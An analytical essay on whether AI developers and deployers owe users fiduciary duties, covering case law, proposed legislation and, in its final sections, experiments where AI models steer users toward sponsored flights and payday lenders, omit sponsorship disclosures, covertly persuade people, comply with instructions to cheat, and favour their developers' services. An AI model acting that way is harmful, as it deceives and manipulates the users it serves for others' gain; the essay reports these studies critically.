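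Consumer law can sometimes provide a remedy for a hidden payment when fiduciary law does not. One customer, Mr Johnson, won because the Court found his relationship with the lender unfair under the Consumer Credit Act 1974. The lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 25% of the loan and 55% of the total interest and fees. The documents said that the dealer chose from a panel of lenders, but this lender had the right of first refusal. The Court awarded Mr Johnson the commission with interest.

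### Why discretion and vulnerability are not enough

As Lange pointed out, employers are not fiduciaries, and each account also has to explain why. Suppose a hospital moves a nurse to night shifts. The change affects her health and family life, she can't see how the managers weighed the alternatives, and she would lose her income if she resigned. Yet the hospital is free to draw up the rota in its own interests, subject to her contract and employment law.

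The undertaking account explains this most directly. The hospital never agreed to put the nurse's interests before its own, and she did not take the job expecting it to. Some versions of the power account can explain it too. Gordon Smith, another of the scholars Laby discusses, distinguishes discretion over how to perform one's own side of a contract from discretion over a resource that belongs to someone else, and the hospital has only the first kind. Miller adds that a fiduciary stands in for the beneficiary and exercises a legal capacity derived from hers, which a hospital does not do when it fills in a rota. Weinrib's shorter formula is harder to reconcile with this result, because an employer changes an employee's legal position by dismissing her.

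The same employer can be a fiduciary in another role. Under the US Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), anyone with discretionary authority over the management of an employee benefit plan or its assets is a fiduciary, and so is anyone paid to give the plan investment advice. A company that runs its own pension plan must therefore manage the pension money loyally, even though it may set wages in its own interest.

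### Fiduciary by status and fiduciary on the facts

Some people, such as trustees, company directors, business partners and lawyers, become fiduciaries by taking up a position, so a client who sues her lawyer does not have to show that their relationship was one of trust. Other people become fiduciaries because of how a particular relationship developed.

In Burdett v. Miller, a US case that Laby describes, the accountant Robert Miller befriended Patricia Burdett after she took a class he taught. He prepared her tax returns and later advised her to invest in ventures in which he had conflicts of interest. The investments collapsed. Judge Richard Posner acknowledged that Miller had no discretion over her assets, but held that he was a fiduciary because he had presented himself as an expert and encouraged her to rely on him without question.

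A court can also find that only part of a relationship is fiduciary. When the internet retailer eToys went public, it used Goldman Sachs as lead underwriter, which is normally an arm's-length commercial role. Its creditors later alleged that Goldman had also advised eToys on the share price without revealing that Goldman stood to gain from a low price. New York's highest court held that these allegations could support a fiduciary duty, but only for the advice.

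This distinction affects what the exposed party has to prove. Burdett needed evidence of years of conversations and dealings, whereas a lawyer's client needs only to show that she was a client. Someone who received advice by telephone and kept no notes may find it hard to establish that the adviser owed her loyalty at all. (Lange argues that companies hosting AI assistants can be fiduciaries on the facts, a claim that a later section examines.)

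### Loyalty, care, good faith and candour

Lange lists four fiduciary duties. One of them, loyalty, consists mainly of prohibitions, such as bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorised profits. An adviser breaches it by steering a client into a friend's mediocre business when better investments are available.

The duty of care is mostly a duty to act. The fiduciary must make a reasonable effort, which includes finding out what the client needs and investigating the options. An adviser who takes no commission but never reads the accounts of the fund he recommends may be loyal and still breach this duty. Good faith requires the fiduciary to be honest and to use a power for the purpose for which it was given. A trustee who withholds money because he dislikes a beneficiary's new husband is not acting in good faith, even though he gains nothing.

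Candour means telling the beneficiary what she needs to know, even if she hasn't asked. In Hahn v. Mirda, a Californian case discussed by Laby, doctors wrongly told a woman she had an aggressive cancer, and she went through chemotherapy and a radical mastectomy. When the doctors discovered the mistake, they did not tell her. She learned of it two years later, when one of them testified in a deposition. The court held that they had a fiduciary duty to tell her as soon as they knew.

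Not every legal system treats all four duties as fiduciary. Courts in England and Australia require professionals to take care but do not class this as a fiduciary duty. Australian law recognises only the prohibitions as fiduciary duties, so disclosure matters there mainly as a way to obtain consent. Courts in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, now treat good faith as part of the duty of loyalty.

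### Giving up the gain

A court can also generally order a fiduciary who breaches the duty of loyalty to hand over the resulting gain, a remedy called disgorgement, even if the client lost nothing and the fiduciary acted honestly. In a negligence claim, by contrast, the client has to prove that the professional's carelessness caused her a loss.

Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) summarises a UK Supreme Court case about three people whom a business had appointed to pursue a lucrative opportunity on its behalf, but who pursued it for themselves. They earned about $170 million and had to hand over about $127.5 million, keeping 25% for the work they had done. According to ICLR's *Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another v Rukhadze and others* (2025), all seven justices held that fiduciaries cannot keep profits that they would have made even without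 the breach.

Disgorgement suits hidden action well because the court does not have to measure the client's loss. An investor can seldom prove what honest advice would have earned her, but a secret commission is a definite sum paid on a particular date, and the court can base its award on that sum.

If fiduciary duties are implied contract terms, a court enforcing them would normally ask what the client would have had without the breach, because contract damages compensate for loss. Easterbrook and Fischel could explain a harsher penalty by saying that clients would have bargained for one, because they catch so few breaches. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any rule can be described as something the parties would have wanted.

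A court can order disgorgement only if someone discovers the payment, and a careless adviser may have gained nothing for the court to take away.

### Financial advisers and lawyers

US federal law treats every investment adviser regulated under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as a fiduciary, whether or not the adviser controls the client's money. Laby explains that courts usually treat brokers, who execute trades and often give advice, as fiduciaries only if the client has given them discretion over the account. Other brokers traditionally had to recommend only suitable investments, a standard that several products may meet even if one pays the broker more. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission imposed a "best interest" obligation on brokers with retail customers, but did not make them fiduciaries. A study by the Commission found that most people assume brokers and advisers owe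 the same duties, so many clients may expect more loyalty from brokers than the law requires.

Lawyers are fiduciaries by status, and courts hold them to some of the strictest duties. However, a client who complains that her lawyer lacked skill has to sue for negligence, because fiduciary claims concern matters such as undisclosed conflicts of interest. In Spera v. Fleming, Hovenkamp & Grayson, a Texas firm had negotiated a $170 million settlement over defective plumbing and was due at least 40% of the recovery. The trial court then held hearings on whether the fees were reasonable. The firm wanted to keep its fees and the clients stood to gain from a reduction, but the firm did not tell them about this conflict until after the court had reduced the fees. An appeal court held that the firm should have warned the clients in time for them to hire another lawyer.

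### Doctors

US courts generally treat doctors as fiduciaries, as the California court did in the misdiagnosis case. California doctors must also disclose any financial or research interest that could affect their recommendations.

In cases about a patient's access to her own medical records, the highest courts of Canada and Australia disagreed about whether a doctor is a fiduciary. In McInerney v MacDonald (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the doctor-patient relationship is fiduciary and that patients are therefore entitled to see their records. In Breen v Williams (1996), the High Court of Australia refused to treat the doctor as a fiduciary. It reasoned that a doctor does not represent the patient as a trustee represents a beneficiary, and that patients can already sue in contract and negligence.

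Norberg v Wynrib, decided in Canada the same year, concerned a doctor who supplied painkillers to an addicted patient in return for sex. Two of the judges held that he had breached a fiduciary duty, while the others found for the patient on different grounds. Such abuse is unlawful under any theory, so whether the duty is fiduciary matters more when a patient wants information and can't prove that she has suffered harm.

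### Insurers and benefit agencies

An insurer usually owes its policyholders good faith rather than loyalty. It has to investigate a claim honestly and treat the policyholder fairly, but it may protect its own funds, which single-minded loyalty would not allow. One of the two remaining claims in the Lokken case alleges that UnitedHealth breached its duty of good faith.

Employee benefit plans in the United States are an exception. An insurer that has discretion to decide claims under an employer's plan is a fiduciary under ERISA, even if it pays claims with its own money. In MetLife v. Glenn (2008), MetLife had encouraged Wanda Glenn, who had a heart condition, to tell Social Security that she could not work. When she succeeded, MetLife received most of her back payment, and it later stopped her disability benefits on the ground that she could do a desk job. The US Supreme Court held that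 an insurer that both decides and pays claims has a conflict of interest, and that judges must weigh this conflict when they decide whether the insurer abused its discretion. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less if it keeps claims staff separate from those responsible for its finances.

Ordinary fiduciary law would require a decision-maker with a conflict of interest to obtain consent or step aside. ERISA lets the insurer keep deciding, which leaves the claimant to show that the conflict mattered in her case. To do that, she needs to know how the insurer organises its claims department and how it has treated other people, but a denial letter doesn't include this information.

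In *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, a book Laby discusses, Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that the state is a fiduciary for the people subject to it because it has discretionary authority over their legal and practical interests. A benefit office has such authority, but so does an employer. Because the office also protects money meant for others, it can't give each claimant undivided loyalty.

The theory has a reasonable answer to this objection. The trustee of a family fund may have to choose which of several children gets money for university. The UK Supreme Court accepts that a fiduciary can serve beneficiaries with competing interests, provided that it uses its power disinterestedly. The same rule would require a benefit office to make impartial decisions rather than generous ones.

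Ordinary administrative law already requires much of that. A claimant can challenge an official who exceeded the powers in the statute, ignored relevant evidence or followed an unfair procedure, whether or not the official is a fiduciary. Disgorgement would rarely add much either, since a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim does not keep the money. It might matter more if the agency hired a private contractor whose fee rose with the number of refusals.

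## Does using AI create a new fiduciary, and who would it be?

When a person receives advice or a service from an AI system, four parties might owe her fiduciary duties: the professional who uses the system, the deployer, the developer and the software itself. The professional often owes such duties already, and nearly all authors reject the software as a fiduciary. They disagree about the deployer and the developer, and about whether courts can impose duties on these companies or whether legislators must do so.

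### The professional who uses the tool

A financial adviser who is a fiduciary remains one after her firm buys an AI system. If the system recommends a fund that pays the firm a commission, she can't defend herself by saying the software chose it. It is less clear how much of her judgment she may hand over to the system.

Trust law gives the strictest answer. In Turner v Turner, an English case reported in 1984, trustees signed whatever the man who had set up the trust put in front of them, without realising that they had any discretion. The judge set their decisions aside because they had never considered whether to make them. The Trustee Act 2000, which covers England and Wales, lets trustees appoint agents for many tasks, including investment, but the trustees of a private family trust cannot use it to delegate the decision about who gets the money. On this reasoning, a trustee who pays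 out whatever a program recommends has not exercised the discretion. Using a program also doesn't add anyone with duties of their own, as appointing a human investment manager would.

But trustees have always taken advice, and they may follow it. A trustee is still deciding if they ask why the program ranked one grandchild's school fees above another's medical bills and would overrule it for a good reason, but probably not if they approve forty payments in ten minutes. The trustee signs the file either way, so a beneficiary would struggle to tell the difference.

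In some services no professional reads the output before the client does. Benthall and Shekman wrote their 2023 design procedure for organisations that already owe fiduciary duties and want to automate part of their work. The designer first studies the context in which the system will operate, then identifies its principals and assesses their best interests, and only then designs the system to be loyal to those interests and as careful as the context requires. For example, if an employer buys a chatbot for its pension plan and writes the specification, engineers might easily treat the employer as the principal. Under the procedure, they would have to name the plan's members instead. The procedure also gives an auditor a decision to check at each step. But because it starts from an organisation that accepts its duties, it can't be used to determine whether the developer of a general-purpose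 chatbot has any.

### Why not the software itself?

An AI agent that books a hotel makes the choice that helps or harms the user. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), gives the usual reasons for rejecting the idea that the agent itself owes her loyalty. The law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. Software has no legal personality, so nobody could enforce a duty against it, and it has no assets to pay a judgment.

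A legislature could make software a legal person, as legislatures did with companies, and require a fund to pay claims against it. But the money would still come from the developer or the deployer, so the user would gain little by suing the software instead of them. She might even be worse off if the companies could limit their liability to what they had paid into the fund.

### Information fiduciaries

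Legal scholars were debating loyalty duties for technology companies well before chatbots became common. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compared companies that collect personal data with doctors and lawyers, who also learn their clients' secrets and may not use them against the client. He drew the comparison to answer the possible claim that limits on a company's use of data violate its freedom of speech, since US law already restricts what professionals do with confidences. He expected less of platforms than of doctors. Platforms could still earn money from data, but they could not win people's trust and then use the data to manipulate them. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) notes that Balkin and his co-author Jonathan Zittrain used Google's behavioural advertising as their example of abuse.

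Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main objection was that the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Advertising revenue grows with the time users spend on the site and the data they reveal. If users would be better off spending less time there and revealing less, the directors can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. Khan and Pozen also doubted that anyone could enforce such a vague duty across so many users, and feared that it would distract from stronger measures, such as competition law or limits on the business model.

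In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin answered the main objection, that a company's duty to its users would conflict with its directors' duty to shareholders. Directors have to pursue shareholders' interests within the law, so obeying a law that requires loyalty to users does not wrong the shareholders, just as paying to meet pollution limits does not. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a similar point about healthcare and finance, where duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

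This seems right as an answer about legal duties, but it doesn't change the company's incentives. Lange thinks these may be harder to remove from AI assistants than from older professions. A firm can abolish an adviser's commission and keep her advice, because the two are separate. But a developer that trains an assistant to keep people engaged has built its own commercial interest into the advice.

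Lange therefore asks which metrics a developer optimises. A measure of actual benefit to the user creates no conflict. User satisfaction is an imperfect substitute, and relying on it is initially a matter of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the measure is misleading but leaves it uncorrected because fixing it would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict outright. The developer must eliminate that conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the system's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. For a company that depends on engagement, stopping could mean closing the product, which again raises Khan and Pozen's doubt that a legal duty can change the business model.

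Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) that information fiduciaries "never took hold in law", and blames the characteristics of the platforms rather than the fiduciary idea. A social network has no defined purpose, and its users delegate little to it and are not vulnerable in the way that people who trust an adviser are. Companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents, which encourages the trust and delegation that were missing.

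### Can courts impose the duty now?

Lange and Marks both think that fiduciary duties can arise from the facts of a relationship between a person and a company that provides an AI system. Lange argued in August 2026 that the decisive fact is an undertaking to act in the user's interest. On this view, the developer of an advice or companionship system gives this undertaking by designing the system to express attentiveness and concern for the user and to encourage her to return. Lange attributes the undertaking to the developer because the developer chose this behaviour and can revise it at any time.

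Lange judges the strength of an undertaking by what the system is for, how much personal disclosure it invites, and how long and continuously people are meant to use it. A developer either is a fiduciary or isn't, but the developer of a companion app owes users more care and candour than the developer of a productivity assistant. The threshold is quite low, since Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets all three criteria once someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and entrusted it with personal context.

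Marks first asks whether the deployer is a fiduciary. A court would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how people relied on it. The system's own speech can therefore create a duty for the deployer. Suppose a company sells a budgeting app, and the app tells a recently widowed user that she can trust it to put her interests first. On Marks's account, that statement could count against the company even if no one there wrote it. At the other end of the range, users project onto a system an authority it never claimed.

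Marks also limits the deployer's duties to loyalty, care and confidentiality, within the scope of what the system undertook to do. The deployer of a "doctor bot" does not take on all of a doctor's obligations. Loyalty would rule out kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance. Care would require competence suited to what the system was built for and can do.

Lange and Marks disagree less than their choice of defendant suggests, because Lange uses "developer" for whoever exercises the relevant control. Under that definition, if a small company builds a divorce-coaching app on a large developer's model, the coaching company owes the user loyalty in the objectives it sets, and the model's developer owes the user loyalty in how it trains the model. Marks's approach gives the user one obvious company to sue. Lange's follows the decisions more closely, but the user would have to find out which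 company made the decision that harmed her.

Genasci Smith and colleagues, also writing in August 2026, think that the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, is unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on either company. They reason that agency law requires a principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. A user can tell an AI agent to book a flight, but she does not control how the company trained or configured the agent. They conclude that agency law can serve as a model for the duty, but that legislators or regulators must create it.

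This argument shows only that the company is probably not the user's agent in the legal sense. A fiduciary need not be under the other person's control. Trustees don't take orders from the beneficiaries, and Judge Posner did not require Patricia Burdett to control her accountant. Lange and Marks rely on cases like Burdett's, where a person invited trust and received it.

The Hopcraft decision is a bigger obstacle for them, at least in the UK, because under it trust is not enough without an undertaking. A shopping assistant in a retailer's app resembles the car dealers in that case, since shoppers know that the retailer wants to sell them things. An app sold as an independent retirement adviser is more like Burdett's accountant. A general-purpose assistant falls somewhere in between. Two of Lange's three indications, disclosure and length of use, measure how much the user has invested in the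 relationship rather than what the company has promised her. A warm manner may not make up for the lack of a promise, since salespeople are often warm too.

Marks is probably right that judges could start with the clearest cases. They would do so one lawsuit at a time, and only for users who had discovered that something was wrong.

### A duty created by statute

The duty that Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create would fall on both developers and deployers and include at least four obligations.

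The company would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee or a revenue-sharing deal. It could not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests. A travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones would breach this rule. The company could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. It would need the user's express approval only before the agent took certain high-stakes actions or acted in sensitive fields such as finance, because an agent that asked permission for everything would not be very useful.

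All this would apply only when the agent acts within the authority the user has delegated to it. This limit is modeled on ERISA, which makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with sectors that already have regulators and fiduciary duties, such as healthcare and finance.

The limit makes the duty easier to define and easier for a company to accept, but it leaves out much of what worries Lange. Someone who discusses her debts with a chatbot every evening for a year and then takes out the loan it recommended has not delegated an action, so the HAI proposal would not cover her, though Lange's theory probably would. The HAI proposal would cover an agent that she uses once to buy a washing machine, but Lange thinks people rely much less on a single-session tool.

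Neither helps much when an institution decides about a person. Gene Lokken delegated nothing to nH Predict, and it was not presented to him as his adviser. The people who used it worked for the insurer, so a rule requiring developers to be loyal to "users" would, if read literally, require loyalty to UnitedHealth. The same problem can arise when a hospital buys software and a doctor uses it. The patient then has to rely on the doctor's own duty to the patient, but a benefit claimant has no professional who owes her such a duty.

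### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 that would turn part of this into federal law. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let anyone using an online platform with more than 50 million US customers appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage content or change settings there. The platform would have to admit rival companies' agents on fair terms. Companies that provide such agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

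Goodman says one aim of the bill is to stop platforms from deploying "double agents", which appear to serve the user while working for the platform. If an Amazon customer chose Amazon's own assistant, Alexa, to manage her purchases, Amazon would have to make it act in her interest rather than the company's. Customers could also bring in a competitor's agent, so the bill combines a duty of loyalty with the kind of competition measure that Khan and Pozen feared such duties would displace.

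The June draft places duties on the agent itself, which must protect the user's data, follow her directions and reasonable expectations, avoid reasonably foreseeable harm, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It also must not act in a way that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". This makes little sense if read literally, because software gains nothing from a referral fee. A court would probably interpret the benefit as one to the provider, and the ban on foreseeable harm would cover many of the same cases. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a pattern of violations by its agents counts as the provider's own. The draft is less clear about whether the provider can be fined for a single breach.

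The bill would apply to only some of the five sectors. The draft's definition of an online provider includes personal finance and AI services, but it would probably exclude an agent that fills in a form on a benefit office's website and a chatbot that only gives advice. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if the agent acts without authority (a later section covers liability).

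### Terms of service

A company could try to avoid any of these duties with a clause saying that its assistant is no substitute for professional advice. Marks would not let standard terms override what the system undertook, because a company should not be able to cultivate trust and then disclaim responsibility for it. Lange reaches the same conclusion because an undertaking usually survives a written disclaimer. The draft Act goes further, and would not let users waive its duties by contract, through terms of service or by "any form of user consent". Anyone deciding what a user could reasonably expect would also have to ignore terms that conflict with those duties.

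That is stricter than ordinary fiduciary law, which accepts informed consent, and stricter than the HAI proposal, which would let a user give informed consent to the use of her data for advertising. The draft Act would not allow this even if she fully understood the arrangement and wanted free use of an agent in return. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees, which some people will not be able to afford.

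A ban on waivers is easier to justify for conflicts of interest than for limits on the service. A clear statement during the conversation that an assistant can't assess a tax question may change what a sensible person relies on it for, and how the system presents itself is a factor in Marks's test. The same statement should count for much less if it appears deep in a document that users don't open.

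### Users with opposed interests

A landlord and a tenant negotiating a lease might both use AI agents from the same company. A law firm could not normally represent both. An AI company with millions of users can hardly check every request for a conflict, and would have to turn many people away if it tried.

Limiting the company's duty to delegated tasks helps with this conflict. The company would have no general duty to benefit the tenant at the landlord's expense, but it could not tell the landlord's agent the highest rent she would accept. Under a similar rule in the draft Act, a provider could share her data only as reasonably necessary for the service she had delegated. The case of two patients who want a specialist's last available appointment is easier, because the company can try equally hard for both without being disloyal to the one who misses out.

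Design decisions that affect everyone are harder to divide up in this way. A developer might make its assistant interrupt very long conversations, which would protect users who are losing touch with reality but annoy those writing a novel. Lange treats each user's relationship with the developer separately and leaves conflicts between users for later work. Plausibly, the rule for trustees with several beneficiaries would apply, and the developer could favour one group over another as long as its own interests don't influence the choice. It would breach its duty if it dropped the interruptions because the novelists pay for a more expensive subscription.

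Knowing what even one user wants is also difficult. People shopping for a coat may care about its price, how it looks to their friends, and how the factory treats its workers. Goodman points out that when an agent misjudges such preferences, it may be hard to distinguish an honest mistake from one that happens to favour the platform.

### Breaches that the user never sees

The traveller whose agent booked the affiliated hotel has no reason to suspect that there was a better offer, and she might have lost only $40. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that private lawsuits alone would hold companies accountable, even if Congress gave users a right to sue. Fiduciary law makes a breach easier to prove. Lange stresses that a decision made under a conflict of interest is a breach whether or not it causes harm, so the traveller would not have to show that the other hotel was better, but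 she would still need to know that the conflict existed.

The first obligation in the HAI brief relies on disclosure by the company. The brief acknowledges that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to turn to. It also proposes that companies report serious incidents, such as unauthorised actions and financial damage, to the FTC. Such reporting would work better for an agent that deletes someone's emails than for one that quietly favours a business partner's hotels.

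Under the draft Act, agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request. When setting fines, the FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation, so a $40 overcharge repeated a million times could become expensive. However, certification by an approved independent body would create a presumption that the provider had complied, which an investigator would need evidence to rebut. Goodman doubts that this evidence is available yet. A log can list what an agent did, but current systems do not produce a reliable account of why. She also warns that the FTC has become less independent since Trump v. Slaughter (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners.

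An AI agent's disloyalty would be easier to find if it came from written instructions than if it came from training. Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), argue that computer scientists have thought carefully about how an agent should interpret vague instructions but have neglected the loyalty and disclosure that agency law demands. A company could divide an agent's loyalty through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally cannot see. The prompt could, for example, tell a shopping agent to prefer merchants that pay the company. A regulator with the power to demand documents could read the prompt and compare it with the company's referral contracts, without having to interpret the model's reasoning. If the model had acquired the preference in training, there would be no such instruction to read. An investigator would have to give the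 agent many similar requests, change who stands to gain, and see whether its choices change.

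## Whom does an AI system favour when interests conflict?

Researchers have tested whose interests AI systems favour by changing who stands to gain. Their results suggest that context may also be a source of disloyalty, in addition to a deployer's instructions and a model's training. For example, a model can infer whose interests it ought to serve from a sentence about whom it reports to.

### Instructions to favour a sponsor

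*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt suggested, but did not order, that the model prioritise airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could choose between two, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much as the other. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that any bias a model had about a particular airline would not affect the results.

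Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 50%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objected that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, which is good for safety, and that the best flight is not always the cheapest. The experiment does not show any live assistant steering its users. But all the models received the same kind of suggestion and responded very differently, so the instruction alone does not explain what they did. The two flights also had comparable schedules, which left little reason to pay double.

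The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose jobs suggested that they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poor. Some of this difference is defensible, because an extra $750 matters less to a rich traveller. Wu and colleagues separated the motives by telling the models the user's wealth and the commission rate, and fitting this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁

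Here c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ the price of the cheaper one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. α is the model's general preference for the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the user's loss, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's gain. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of a user with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for one with $200,000. Most models favoured the sponsor but also adjusted to the user's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, so they were not mainly recommending whatever paid the company most. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

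In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the alternative, they left out its price 21% of the time and its sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus never left out the price and hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably, but it left out the sponsorship in at least 95% of these replies. By fiduciary standards, it did fairly well on loyalty but badly on candour. View from the Wing points out that the users had not asked about sponsorship, but a fiduciary has to disclose a conflict of interest without being asked.

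The most worrying result concerned payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote them when the user's benefit required it, and the user described serious money problems. Of the ten models with results in the paper, nine recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of trials.

Most models recommended fewer sponsored flights when the system prompt told them to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended more, reaching rates above 90%. Deployers that add such an instruction therefore need to test its effect.

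### A replication, and a prompt that helps

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer users. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from between 10% and 15% for users with $500 to about 90% for those with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed its rate by only a few percentage points.

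The exact rates are less reliable than these patterns, because both teams used another language model to judge some of the replies and the rates depend heavily on which judge is used. On the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, one judge counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight and another counted 71%. In an early version of the replication the figure was 4.7%, because the judge had used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict.

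Maier and colleagues' estimate of α for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.81, appears to be on a different scale from the original 0.86, though they report that the two are close. Their estimate is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original estimates seem to be probabilities, because they all lie between 0 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Opus has a value of 0, which would mean a 50% chance if it were in log-odds.

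The replication also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short request to their message. The most effective request was for the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. For GPT-4o, a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer had reduced them from 45% to 26%.

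The table itself may not account for most of the reduction. A request to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, which didn't ask for a table, reduced the rate for open-weight models to 2.4%. Asking the model to act as "my independent travel advisor" worked much worse, leaving the rate at 20%. Giving the model a specific rule for choosing seems to protect the user better than asking it to be independent.

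This defence suits flights because travellers know roughly what they want and can compare prices. A client choosing between two pension funds or two legal strategies usually can't give the model such a rule, which is why she needs advice. The table also helps only if the model has retrieved the cheaper option. A system that has retrieved only sponsored flights can list them neutrally and still mislead the user.

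The replication confirmed the result on payday lenders. The open-weight models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts came from a keyword search that also included replies warning against the lenders, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2%. Maier and colleagues argue that asking a model to compare options would not protect someone in financial distress, and that only safety training can. They tested their prompts only on flights, so asking a model to compare every way of paying a bill, including not borrowing, might still help. They also conclude that current chat models do not refuse to promote predatory products by default. They did not test Claude 4.5 Opus, and the earlier result for that model counts against such a general conclusion.

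### Whether people notice

A chatbot can steer people towards sponsored products, and they may not notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 participants to choose an eBook to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61.2% did. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce this effect. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% of participants detected the promotion.

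The evidence that these readers were worse off is weaker. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), participants could also choose between the book and $1, and their choices showed no significant decline in how they valued a book chosen with the persuasive chatbot. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were probably no worse than the others. An advertiser that pays for promotion because its product is poor would do more harm.

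### Dishonesty by delegation

A deployer can get an AI system to act disloyally without openly instructing it to. Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), paid people according to the number they reported from a die roll, so that they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or only setting a goal on a scale between accuracy and profit. Cheating was most common among those who set a goal, only 12% to 16% of whom were honest.

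The likely reason is that a vague instruction lets people benefit from a lie without having to ask for one. A manager who would never tell a clerk to refuse valid claims might be comfortable giving a system the goal of lower spending. In Erlei's experiment on credence goods, by contrast, a small majority of experts chose an objective for the AI that gave some weight to the client's interests. The objectives were clearly described, so a selfish choice was harder for the experts to disguise, even from themselves.

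Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. The models were far more likely than the humans to comply when asked to cheat fully, although people did not always ask the models to cheat more often. Instructions forbidding dishonesty reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A company that relies on its employees to object to dishonest orders therefore loses some protection when it replaces them with a model.

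### Preferences from training

Some models favour particular companies without being asked. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents could choose which company's AI service to build into a program. Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's service more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. After learning that the rival service was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not.

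This looks like a conflict of interest, since each developer earns money when programs use its service. It isn't evidence that either company trained its model to do this. A model may have been trained on more examples of its own developer's software, and a coding product may have standing instructions that mention that software. Customers pay the resulting bills whether or not the bias is deliberate.

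*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that 12 agent models, searching across three domains, favoured items from certain sources over others that met the same requirements, and sometimes over others that met them better. Giving the agents missing information and asking them to reconsider their assumptions about sources reduced this preference.

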